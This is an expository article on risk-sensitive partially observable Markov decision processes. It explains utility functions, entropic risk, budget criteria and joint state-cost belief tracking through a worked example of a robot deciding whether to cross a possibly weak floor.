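# Risk-sensitive POMDPs: expressing safety through utility functions instead of hard constraints

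## What is a risk-sensitive POMDP?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions using noisy observations, without seeing the true state of the world. Every action has a cost, and the standard aim is to find a plan that minimizes the average total cost. In a risk-sensitive POMDP, the planner applies an increasing function, called the utility function, to the total cost before taking the average. If this function curves upward, each further unit of cost weighs more than the last, so the planner can prefer a plan that always costs somewhat more over one with a small chance of disaster. A designer can therefore ask for safety without listing forbidden events or setting a maximum probability of failure. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, list robotics, remote state estimation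 and building evacuation among the recent applications of risk-sensitive control.

### The model and the belief

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the POMDP model for readers in artificial intelligence. They open with the example of a robot in an office building. It sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner. After a while, it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, which a single best guess with an error margin cannot express.

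Formally, a POMDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of possible observations $\Omega$, plus three functions:

- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when $a$ has led to $s'$.
- $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking $a$ in $s$. (Kaelbling and colleagues use rewards; a cost is a reward with its sign flipped.)

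"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Since the agent cannot see $s$, it keeps a belief $b$, which is a probability $b(s)$ for every state given all that it has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

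The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A policy fixes what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. One run under a policy produces one total cost, $C=\sum_t \beta^t c(s_t,a_t)$, where a discount factor $\beta$ below 1 makes later costs count for less and $\beta=1$ means no discounting. $C$ is a random quantity, so the same policy may cost 2 today and 21 tomorrow. If the planner only wants a low average of $C$, the belief is all that the agent needs to remember: no further detail of its past could improve its choices. (That convenience does not, in general, survive the introduction of a utility function.)

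### A floor that may be weak

Suppose a robot must get past a floor that is weak with probability 0.05. Crossing costs 1 if the floor is sound and 20 if it is weak, because the robot breaks through. A detour always costs 3. The robot may also scan the floor once before choosing, at a cost of 1. The scan is correct with probability 0.9 whether the floor is sound or weak. After scanning, the robot crosses if the report is "sound" and detours if it is "weak". Costs are not discounted.

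The hidden state is the condition of the floor, and the initial belief that it is weak is 0.05. The scan is an ordinary action that doesn't change the state but produces a useful observation. POMDPs have no separate class of sensing actions, and Kaelbling and colleagues stress that in general every action both changes the world and yields information. Their office robot can discover a dead end by crashing into it. Crossing the floor would also reveal for certain whether it is weak, but at the risk of it giving way.

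The scan reports "weak" with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and most of these reports are false alarms. After such a report, the belief that the floor is weak is 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32, so the floor is still about twice as likely to be sound as weak. After a report of "sound", the belief falls to 0.005/0.86, or about 0.006. Crossing at belief $b$ has an expected cost of $1+19b$, which exceeds the detour's cost of 3 when $b$ is above 2/19, or about 0.105. After running the scan, even a planner that minimizes only expected cost would therefore take the detour if the report was "weak" and cross if it was "sound".

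| Plan | Possible total costs | Expected total cost | Chance of breaking through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 (95%), 20 (5%) | 1.95 | 5% |
| Scan, then follow the report | 2 (85.5%), 4 (14%), 21 (0.5%) | 2.375 | 0.5% |
| Detour | 3 (100%) | 3 | 0 |

The expected costs are 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 for crossing and 0.855 × 2 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.005 × 21 = 2.375 for scanning. So the risk-neutral planner, which minimises expected total cost, crosses. A free scan would lower the expected cost from 1.95 to 1.375, but the scan costs 1, which is more than the 0.575 it saves.

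This risk-neutral planner compares options only by their mean cost. Suppose another floor is weak with probability 1 in 2,000, and breaking through it costs 1,901. Crossing it also costs 1.95 on average (0.9995 × 1 + 0.0005 × 1,901), so the planner is indifferent between the two floors, and between either floor and a guaranteed cost of 1.95.

Minimising expected total cost makes sense when losses average out over many runs. If the robot passes thousands of such floors, and a workshop can repair it for 20 each time, its average cost will be about 1.95 a floor, and crossing is sensible. Hou, in *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion*, calls this aim inappropriate for high-stake planning problems. That is too strong as a general rule, but it holds when losses can't average out, either because the robot crosses only once or because the first accident puts it permanently out of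 action.

### Applying the utility function to the total cost

Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, state the risk-sensitive objective in a general form. The process in their model has a part that the agent observes and a part that it does not, and the policy may use only the observed history. Costs may depend on the hidden part, so the agent may not even know how much it has spent so far. The planner looks for the policy that minimises

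$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big]$$

where $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing, so that a higher total is always worse. With $U(C)=C$ this is the ordinary risk-neutral POMDP again. A convex $U$, one that bends upward, makes the planner risk-averse, and a concave one makes it risk-seeking. (Readers used to utilities of money will expect the reverse. The reversal comes from counting costs instead of gains, and some authors say "disutility" to mark it.)

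Expected utilities are awkward numbers to read. Replace $U$ by $5U+7$ and every one of them changes, though the ranking of the plans does not. The certainty equivalent takes care of this by translating the result back into units of cost:

$$\mathrm{CE}(C) = U^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[U(C)]\big)$$

The certainty equivalent is the sure cost that the agent finds exactly as bad as the gamble. Because $U$ is increasing, the plan with the lowest expected utility also has the lowest certainty equivalent, so the planner can minimise either one.

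One of the simplest convex utility functions is the square of the total cost. Crossing the floor then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 400 = 20.95, and the square root gives a certainty equivalent of 4.58. For the scan, the expected square is 7.865 and the certainty equivalent is 2.80. The detour stays at 3 because the certainty equivalent of a sure cost is the cost itself. This changes the order of the plans, so a planner with this utility function scans. It would accept a sure cost of up to 4.58 to avoid the crossing, which the risk-neutral planner values at 1.95.

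Bäuerle and Rieder also give an approximation that explains where the extra comes from. Written for costs, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}(C) \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{U''(\mathbb{E}[C])}{U'(\mathbb{E}[C])}\,\mathrm{Var}[C]$$

so a risk-averse planner adds a surcharge for variance, and the curvature of $U$ sets the rate. It is only a guide. For the scan, whose costs mostly lie close together, the approximation gives 2.84 against a true 2.80. For the crossing it gives 6.35 against 4.58. Rare, large losses are where the approximation is at its worst, and they are also the usual reason for wanting a risk-averse planner.

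It matters that $U$ applies to the total cost and not to each step, because a planner that squared each cost and added up the squares would be solving an ordinary POMDP with different costs. A robot that scans, gets a false all-clear and breaks through has a total cost of 21, and $21^2$ is 441, whereas the separate squares add up to 1 + 400 = 401. The gap widens in longer runs, where many modest costs can add up to a disastrous total.

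In this small example, the designer could also make the planner more cautious by raising the cost of breaking through. If that cost were above about 29.4 instead of 20, even the risk-neutral planner would scan, and above 145 it would take the detour. But the 20 may be accurate, for example as hours of repair, and inflating it mixes up how bad an accident is with how much the designer minds risking one. Raising the cost also works only because a single event carries all of the risk. When the danger comes from many small costs adding up, there is no single cost to raise.

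### From economics to hidden states

The utility function comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a function $U$ such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected $U$. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) applied this idea to sequences of decisions. The agent in their model sees the state and has constant risk sensitivity, which corresponds to an exponential utility function. The paper gives one method for processes of limited duration and another for processes that run forever.

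Control engineers followed within a year. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimised the expected exponential of a quadratic cost for linear systems with random disturbances. The best controller depends on the covariance of the noise, whereas in the ordinary version of the problem the engineer can design the controller as if there were no noise.

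Researchers added hidden states almost immediately, though only for linear systems. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson (1974) added noisy measurements to the problem in *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise*, and Whittle extended the linear theory with hidden states through the 1980s and 1990s. For models with finitely many states, Gheorghe published an early treatment in 1977 that used the ordinary belief as the agent's memory. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus point out in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models* that the belief is not a sufficient summary of the past under an exponential utility function, which invalidates Gheorghe's claims of optimality.

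James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, found a summary that does suffice, called an "information state". Baras and James (1997) extended it to models with finitely many states in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*. James and colleagues also examined two limiting cases. As risk aversion goes to zero, the problem becomes the risk-neutral one. As the noise shrinks and risk aversion grows in proportion, the problem becomes a game against an opponent who picks the disturbances, which connects risk-sensitive planning to the design of controllers that must withstand the worst case.

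Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus then used the correct method to study how risk aversion changes the plan for a machine that may have failed without the operator knowing. Keeping a failed machine costs $C$ per period, replacing it costs a larger sum $R$, and each signal about its condition is right more than half the time. Both the risk-neutral and the risk-averse controller replace the machine once the estimated probability of failure crosses a threshold. But as $R$ rises, the risk-averse controller stops replacing at a lower $R$ than the risk-neutral one does.

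The reason is easiest to see with three periods left and a machine that has certainly failed. Keeping it costs $3C$ for sure. Replacing it is the uncertain option, because it costs $R$ now and another $C$ at the end if the new machine fails in time. Risk aversion in this technical sense is therefore an aversion to uncertain and extreme *total cost*. It leads to what an engineer would call safe behaviour only when the costs make the unsafe outcome the extreme one, as they do in the floor example.

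Work on utility functions other than the exponential came later. In 2010 Marecki and Varakantham published an exact algorithm for finite runs that accepts any piecewise-linear, non-decreasing utility function. Bäuerle and Rieder published their general treatment in a journal in 2017. In *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019) still reported only partial progress on combining risk with partial observability, and said that most articles covered only the exponential case. Their paper handles utility functions that are sums of several exponentials.

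### One name, several objectives

The term "risk-sensitive POMDP" refers to at least three different problems. Bäuerle and Rieder use it for expected utility with any continuous, strictly increasing utility function $U$. Much of the older literature uses it only for exponential utility. In *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* (2016), Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham use it for maximising the probability that the total cost stays within a budget set by the user. They trace this criterion to 1998 work by Yu, Lin and Yan on processes whose state the agent can see. One of their motivating examples is the driver of an electric car, who cares less about arriving a few minutes early than about not being stranded on the highway.

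The budget criterion is also formally an expected utility. Its utility function is a step, which makes every total within the budget equally good and every total above it equally bad. Because a step is neither continuous nor strictly increasing, Bäuerle and Rieder's results do not directly cover it, and it can behave quite differently from a smooth convex function. If the robot has a budget of 2, crossing stays within it with probability 0.95, scanning does so with probability 0.855, and the detour never does, so the planner crosses. If the budget is 5, the detour is certain to stay within it, so the planner detours. The scan, which the squared cost favoured, is not the best plan at any budget. The size of an overshoot also has no effect, so with either budget the planner would choose the same plan if breaking through cost 2,000 instead of 20.

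Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use "risk-sensitive" more broadly still, for the optimized certainty equivalent, a family of measures that includes the exponential case. Notation also varies within the exponential literature. Bäuerle and Rieder write the utility function as $\frac{1}{\gamma}e^{\gamma C}$, where a positive $\gamma$ means risk aversion. Chapman and Smith use a parameter $\theta$ that equals $-2\gamma$, so a negative $\theta$ means risk aversion. Copying a risk-averse value from one paper into the other's formula without changing its sign therefore produces a risk-seeking planner.

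## How does the shape of a utility function express a preference for safety?

The slope of a utility function at a given total cost is the weight of the next unit of cost. If the function is linear, every unit weighs the same and the planner is risk-neutral. The slope of a convex function rises with total cost, so later units weigh more. With $U(C)=e^{0.1C}$, for example, each unit weighs about 10.5% more than the one before it, and the twentieth weighs 6.7 times as much as the first.

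This makes a gamble worse than a sure cost equal to its mean. Crossing the floor costs 1 or 20, with a mean of 1.95. A sure cost of 1.95 has a utility of $e^{0.195}=1.215$ under this function, but the crossing has an expected utility of $0.95e^{0.1}+0.05e^{2}=1.419$, because the function gives so much extra weight to the rare cost of 20. The crossing is as bad as a sure cost of 3.50, which is its certainty equivalent. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[U(C)]\ge U(\mathbb{E}[C])$ for a convex $U$, so the certainty equivalent is never below the mean. On a graph, the expected utility of a two-outcome gamble lies on the straight line joining two points of the convex curve, and that line is above the curve.

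### Measuring the curvature

Convexity fixes the direction of the preference. Its strength depends on how fast the slope rises in proportion to the slope itself:

$$r(C)=\frac{U''(C)}{U'(C)}$$

This is the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. (For utilities of money it has a minus sign.) Multiplying $U$ by 5 changes no decisions but multiplies $U''$ by 5, and dividing by $U'$ cancels that factor. Pratt's 1964 paper *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (reprinted in 2013) related the measure to the premium a person would pay to be rid of a risk.

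Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, starts the derivation from an agent who can either bear a small gamble $\varepsilon$ with mean zero or pay a fixed sum $a$ to avoid it. In terms of costs, with an expected total of $m$, the agent is indifferent when $\mathbb{E}[U(m+\varepsilon)]=U(m+a)$. For a small gamble the left side is close to $U(m)+\tfrac12U''(m)\mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon]$ and the right side to $U(m)+U'(m)\,a$. Equating them gives

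$$a\approx\tfrac12\,r(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon]$$

which is the surcharge in Bäuerle and Rieder's mean-plus-variance approximation. The derivation drops every term beyond the second, so it holds only if the gamble is small compared with the distance over which the utility function bends.

An alternative to a utility function is to minimise the mean cost plus some multiple of the variance. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, mention this existing approach but prefer utility theory, which derives its rule from axioms about rational choice. In the floor example, the cost of crossing has a variance of 17.15. If the planner adds twice the variance to the mean, crossing scores 36.2, so the planner would choose a certain cost of 20 instead. That is a mistake, because crossing never costs more than 20 and usually costs 1. No increasing utility function can produce this mistake,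 since its certainty equivalent always lies between the best and the worst possible cost.

### Why per-step utilities fail

Koenig and Simmons suspected that other researchers had neglected risk-sensitive planning because it looked too easy, as if they only had to replace each cost with its utility and could keep the same planning method. This usually gives wrong answers because the utilities of the individual costs do not add up to the utility of the total cost, as with the squared costs earlier.

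If the planner squares each cost separately, the best plan depends on how the designer divides the work into actions. In the floor example, if the detour is a single action costing 3, it scores 9 and the scanning plan scores 5.115, so the robot scans. If the designer models the same detour as three actions costing 1 each, the detour scores 3 and the scanning plan scores 4.275, so the robot takes the detour. When the planner squares the total cost instead, the robot scans in both cases.

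Per-step utilities also ignore what the agent has already spent. In an example from Koenig and Simmons, the agent must choose between a sure cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. It minimizes the expected value of $\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the total cost. This function is concave, which makes the agent risk-seeking. If it has already spent 0.10, the sure option gives $\sqrt{0.58}=0.762$ and the gamble gives 0.748, so it gambles. If it has already spent 1.00, the sure option gives 1.217 and the gamble gives 1.232, so it takes the sure cost. A planner that took the square root of each cost separately would compare 0.693 with 0.658 and gamble in both cases.

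So with most utility functions, the best action depends on the running total as well as on the situation ahead. This seriously complicates planning, but exponential utility avoids the problem.

### Exponential utility and entropic risk

For $U(C)=e^{\gamma C}$ with $\gamma>0$, the Arrow-Pratt measure is $\gamma$ at every cost. If the agent has already spent $k$, then $e^{\gamma(k+C)}=e^{\gamma k}e^{\gamma C}$, so the past multiplies the expected utility of every remaining plan by the same factor and leaves their order alone. The certainty equivalent is the entropic risk

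$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]$$

and adding $k$ to every outcome raises it by exactly $k$. Koenig and Simmons call this the "delta property", following Howard and Matheson. Only linear and exponential functions have it. (*Constant Exchange Risk Properties* adds the caveat that this needs "appropriate regularity conditions".)

The table gives the certainty equivalents of the three plans. The second column gives $\ln 2/\gamma$, the increase in the total that doubles the weight of one more unit.

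| $\gamma$ | Weight doubles every | Cross | Scan, then follow the report | Detour | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.95 | 2.38 | 3 | Cross |
| 0.02 | 34.7 | 2.14 | 2.40 | 3 | Cross |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.50 | 2.58 | 3 | Scan |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 6.79 | 3.26 | 3 | Detour |
| 1 | 0.7 | 17.00 | 15.70 | 3 | Detour |

The robot crosses if $\gamma$ is below about 0.044, scans if $\gamma$ is between about 0.044 and 0.174, and takes the detour if $\gamma$ is higher. Its choice stays the same within each range. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove that this pattern holds generally for processes of limited duration whose state the agent can see. A finite set of policies covers all values of the risk parameter, and each policy is optimal on one or more intervals.

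More risk aversion can make accidents more likely, because as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the entropic risk approaches the worst possible cost, however improbable. That cost is 20 for crossing and 21 for scanning, so above a $\gamma$ of about 2.3 the planner ranks crossing above scanning, even though scanning cuts the chance of breaking through from 5% to 0.5%. The detour is still the best plan, but if it were blocked, an extremely risk-averse robot would cross without scanning to save the cost of the scan.

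At $\gamma=0.1$, the mean-plus-variance approximation, $\mathbb{E}[C]+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\mathrm{Var}[C]$, gives 2.81 for crossing instead of the exact 3.50, so it wrongly ranks crossing above the detour. It still ranks scanning first, at 2.49, so the error would matter only to a robot without a scanner. Most of the error comes from ignoring the skewness of the cost distribution. The next term in the series depends on the third central moment, which is large and positive when a rare outcome is far worse than the rest, and this term alone adds 0.49. For a robot without a scanner, crossing is the better choice up to $\gamma=0.122$ under the approximation, but only up to 0.077 under the exact calculation.

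A drawback of constant risk aversion is that the effect of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost at $\gamma=0.1$ affects the choice of plan just as doubling $\gamma$ would, and the robot switches from the scan to the detour. If the designer only changes the units, say from hours to minutes, they must divide $\gamma$ by 60 to keep the same plan.

Discounting also makes the robot's risk aversion vary. When the planner applies $U$ to the discounted total, a cost $C$ that falls $t$ steps ahead enters as $\beta^tC$, so the robot plans for it with an effective risk parameter of $\gamma\beta^t$. With $\gamma=0.2$, $\beta=0.95$ and a floor ten steps away, the effective parameter is 0.12, ignoring the slight discounting during the passage itself, and the robot plans to scan. If it replans on arrival, the parameter is back at 0.2 and it takes the detour.

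Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, avoid such reversals by applying the entropic risk to the remaining cost at every step. They regard this as a different objective, not an approximation to the first. It discourages the agent from entering risky states at any point, which may be desirable or too conservative. Risk measured over the whole run is often easier to interpret. Without discounting, the two versions coincide for the entropic risk. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kupper and Schachermayer proved that the entropic risk and the plain average are the only relevant measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes and give the same answer whether evaluated step by step or all at once.

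### The worst case at a price

The entropic risk has a second reading, in which the planner minimises ordinary expected cost but distrusts its own probabilities. An imaginary adversary may replace the model's distribution $P$ by another distribution $Q$, and must pay for the change:

$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\frac1\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

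KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The adversary incurs a penalty of $1/\gamma$ per unit of divergence, so a larger $\gamma$ reduces the penalty for distortion and makes the planner more cautious.

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{\gamma C}$ and rescale, giving $q_i^*=p_ie^{\gamma C_i}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma C}]$. To check this, substitute $q^*$ into the definition of the divergence. For any $Q$,

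$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\frac1\gamma\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\rho_\gamma(C)-\frac1\gamma\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The last term is never negative and vanishes only at $Q=Q^*$, so the maximum is the entropic risk.

At $\gamma=0.1$, an adversary facing the crossing plan raises the chance of a weak floor from 5% to 26%. The expected cost becomes 5.95 and the distortion penalty is 2.44, and the difference is the 3.50 in the table. Raising the chance to 50% would leave the adversary with only 2.20, because the expected cost would be 10.5 but the penalty would be 8.30.

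The distortion depends on the plan. If the robot scans, the adversary raises the chance of a weak floor only to 8.3%, but also makes the scanner miss 38% of weak floors instead of 10%. Together these changes raise the chance of breaking through from 0.5% to 3.2%. If the robot takes the detour, the adversary gains nothing from any distortion, because every outcome has a cost of 3.

This gives the planner a guarantee about modelling errors. Whatever the true distribution $Q$, the true expected cost is at most $\rho_\gamma(C)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/\gamma$. For instance, if the true probability of a weak floor is 0.10, the bound for crossing at $\gamma=0.1$ is 3.71, and the true expected cost is 2.90. But the guarantee doesn't cover events to which the model gives zero probability. Any $Q$ that allows such an event has an infinite divergence, so the adversary can never use it. A risk-averse planner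 therefore exaggerates the dangers in its model but can't account for dangers the model omits. If the detour passes under a loose ceiling that nobody has modelled, the detour's certainty equivalent stays at 3 for every $\gamma$.

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the correspondence to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees the state. They let the adversary change the transition probabilities at every step, and prove that planning against it gives the same values and best policy as planning with a step-by-step risk measure. They call the model "soft" in contrast to a standard robust planner, which allows any distribution inside a fixed set and none outside it, so the designer has to choose the boundary. For hidden states, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) cites earlier results in control theory showing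 that robust and exponential risk-sensitive control of partially observed systems are equivalent. Economists use the same formula, and *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) traces its use in the robust-control tradition of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent.

Even a designer with no strong feeling about risk therefore has a good reason to use an exponential utility function if they trust the costs but doubt the probabilities.

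### Shapes whose caution changes with the running total

With other utility functions, the agent can become more or less cautious as costs accumulate. The table compares six of these functions on the floor example, for a robot with no accumulated cost and for one with an accumulated cost of 25.

| Utility function | Risk aversion $r(C)$ | Plan at the start | Plan after spending 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
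| Linear: $C$ | 0 | Cross | Cross |
| Exponential: $e^{0.1C}$ | 0.1 | Scan | Scan |
| Power: $C^2$ | $1/C$ | Scan | Cross |
| Piecewise-linear: $C+2\max(0,C-5)$ | 0 except at the bend | Scan | Cross |
| Linear plus exponential: $C+0.1e^{0.2C}$ | Rises from 0.004 towards 0.2 | Cross | Detour |
| Step: 0 up to a budget of 5, then 1 | Undefined at the step | Detour | Indifferent |

A power function $C^p$ with $p>1$ has a risk aversion of $(p-1)/C$. For a robot that has not yet incurred any cost, exponents below about 1.25 select crossing, those up to about 2.24 select the scan, and higher ones select the detour. The choice of units does not affect this ranking, because doubling every cost doubles every certainty equivalent. The weakness of power functions is that risk aversion falls as the accumulated cost grows. With the squared cost, the robot stops scanning and starts crossing once its accumulated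 cost exceeds about 15.4. This is an odd result for a function chosen for safety, and it is not apparent from the convexity of $C^2$.

Piecewise-linear functions are easier to explain to the people who have to approve them. The one in the table gives each unit of cost a weight of 1 up to a total of 5 and a weight of 3 beyond it, which might describe a mission whose delays start to hold up other teams after five hours. The robot crosses if the weight beyond 5 is below about 1.6, scans if it is between about 1.6 and 8.8, and takes the detour if it is higher. However, the planner is risk-neutral along each straight segment, so it compares two gambles by their means alone when all their possible costs fall on the same side of 5. Adding bends brings the function closer to a smooth curve, and Hou notes that piecewise-linear functions can approximate utility functions of any form. Liu and Koenig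 (2006), in *Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions*, also allow exponential tails, which keep the planner risk-averse beyond the last bend.

The linear-plus-exponential function is the only one in the table that makes the robot more careful as its losses mount. With this function, the robot crosses at first, scans once it has spent about 3.8, and takes the detour once it has spent about 20.8. This matches the common view, described in *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications* (Li, 2022), that people are usually risk-averse and move towards risk neutrality as they get richer. A robot that starts with fixed resources gets poorer as it spends them, so the same pattern makes it more risk-averse.

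It belongs to a family that Bell identified in *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* (1988) by asking which utility functions let a person's preference between two gambles reverse at most once as wealth increases. Linear and exponential functions never allow a reversal. The only others that qualify are quadratics, sums of two exponentials, a linear function plus an exponential, and a linear function times an exponential. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* derives the same six kinds of function from a different condition.

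A utility function whose risk aversion falls steadily with wealth can still produce preferences that are hard to justify. Li illustrates this with a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. One bet wins \$10,000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise wins \$1,000. The other wins \$3,000 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses \$2,000. The gambler prefers the first bet with \$2,500 in hand, the second with \$5,000 and the first again with \$10,000. The second reversal would be hard to explain to a client. *Strong One-Switch Utility* calls the linear-plus-exponential family particularly attractive, partly because it can combine risk aversion that decreases with wealth and a simple separation of expected return from risk. However, Liu and Koenig (2005) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions* that planning becomes computationally harder because the problem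 no longer breaks down into independent parts.

### Budgets and the step function

The step function is the easiest utility function to state, and maximising its expected value maximises the chance of staying within a budget. But lowering the budget can make the robot less safe.

If the budget is 3, only the detour is certain to stay within it, so the robot takes the detour. If the budget is 2.5, the detour always exceeds it, and the robot crosses because crossing stays within the budget more often than scanning does. Cutting the budget to make the robot more careful would therefore raise its chance of breaking through from zero to 5%. A budget of 20 or more doesn't make the robot careful either, because crossing never exceeds it and the planner rates crossing and the detour equally.

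The reversal happens because the step function is not convex. A small extra cost that takes the agent over budget sharply lowers its utility, but further costs have no effect, so an agent that can't stay within the budget by safe means has good reason to gamble. Sometimes the designer wants this. Koenig and Simmons give the example of a robot in a timed competition that is at best a little faster than its rivals and perhaps a bit slower. Its builders want to win and don't care whether it otherwise comes second or last, so it should take chances. For a robot that could fall through a floor, however, the size of the loss matters.

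Hou also describes a harsher function from earlier work, which turns the preference into a hard constraint by assigning an infinitely bad utility to any outcome beyond a limit. With a limit of 10, this function would rule out the scan as completely as crossing, because the scan has a 0.5% chance of a total of 21. Only the detour would remain.

The exponential can serve as a smooth stand-in for a budget. Since $e^{\gamma(C-T)}$ is at least 1 whenever $C\ge T$, and positive otherwise, its average can't be smaller than the chance of reaching $T$:

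$$\Pr(C\ge T)\le e^{-\gamma T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma C}\big]$$

Marthe and colleagues use this inequality, known as Chernoff's bound, to search for policies with a low probability of a bad total. They try every $\gamma$ and keep the best result. For a total of 20 or more, the tightest bound is 5% for crossing, which is exact, and 0.8% for scanning, where the true probability is 0.5%. For a total of 2.5 or more, the tightest bound for crossing is 99%, while the true probability is still 5%.

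## What must the agent remember when both the state and the cost so far are hidden?

A risk-neutral agent can choose its actions using only its belief, because the cost so far adds the same amount to the expected total cost of every remaining plan. With a curved utility function, the belief alone is no longer enough. For example, the robot that squares its total cost switches from scanning to crossing once its cost so far exceeds about 15.4, even though its belief that the floor is weak is still 5%.

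The cost so far may also be hidden. Suppose the robot reaches the floor along a passage that rests on the same beams. If the beams are sound, the passage costs nothing. If they are weak, they have sagged and bent the robot's suspension, which will cost 10 to repair. No sensor registers the damage, so the robot's belief that the floor is weak is still 5%. A second robot faces the same floor and also has a 5% chance of a bent suspension, but its damage would come from a rough delivery, independent of the floor's condition.

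The table gives the certainty equivalent of each plan under the squared total cost, with the possible repair included.

| Plan | First robot: damage only if the floor is weak | Second robot: damage unrelated to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 6.78 | 5.28 |
| Scan, then follow the report | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| Detour | 4.12 | 4.12 |

Both robots have the same belief about the floor and the same distribution of past costs, yet the first should take the detour and the second should scan. If the first robot breaks through the floor, it always has a bent suspension too, for a total cost of at least 30, and squaring makes such totals count heavily. The second robot will almost never suffer both. The agent therefore has to track the joint distribution of the state and the cost so far, because a separate distribution for each isn't enough.

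### Tracking the state and the cost together

The solution of Bäuerle and Rieder is to track the joint distribution $\mu(s,k)$, the probability that the hidden state is $s$ and the cost so far is $k$, given everything the agent has done and observed. In a finite POMDP, the update after action $a$ and observation $o$ at step $t$ is

$$\mu'(s',k')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\displaystyle\sum_{(s,k):\;k+\beta^t c(s,a)=k'}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,k)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

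where $b(s)=\sum_k\mu(s,k)$ is the ordinary belief. This is Bayes' rule again, except that every possible state now carries its own running totals, and each total rises by whatever the action costs in that state. The denominator is the same as before because the chance of an observation depends on the state and not on past spending. Bäuerle and Rieder prove by induction that the result is the correct conditional distribution of state and cost.

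The first robot starts with $\mu(\text{sound},0)=0.95$ and $\mu(\text{weak},10)=0.05$. If it scans and the report is "weak", both totals rise by 1 and the probabilities change just as the belief did, giving $\mu(\text{sound},1)=0.679$ and $\mu(\text{weak},11)=0.321$.

Although the agent can't see the state or the cost, it can always calculate $\mu$. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore treat $\mu$ as the state of a new decision problem in which nothing is hidden. The new problem has no costs along the way. The agent pays once, at the end, when the planner applies the utility function to the accumulated total:

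$$V_0(\mu)=\sum_{s,k}\mu(s,k)\,U(k),\qquad V_{n+1}(\mu)=\min_a\sum_o\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_n(\mu'_{a,o})$$

Here $V_n(\mu)$ is the lowest expected utility that the agent can reach with $n$ steps left, and $\mu'_{a,o}$ is the updated distribution.

For the first robot with the squared cost, the calculation works backwards from the choice after the scan. If the report is "weak", the expected utility is 311.6 for crossing and 73.9 for the detour, so the robot would take the detour. If the report is "sound", the values are 9.6 for crossing and 17.0 for the detour, so it would cross. These reports have probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, so the scan has a value of 0.14 × 73.9 + 0.86 × 9.6, or about 18.6. Taking the detour at once is better, with a value of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 169 = 17.

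In their main theorem for runs of limited length, Bäuerle and Rieder prove that this recursion gives the true optimum and that there is an optimal policy that depends only on the observed part of the state, on $\mu$ and, if costs are discounted, on the current discount factor $\beta^t$. They call their continuity and boundedness assumptions "quite strong", but these cover models with finitely many states and actions.

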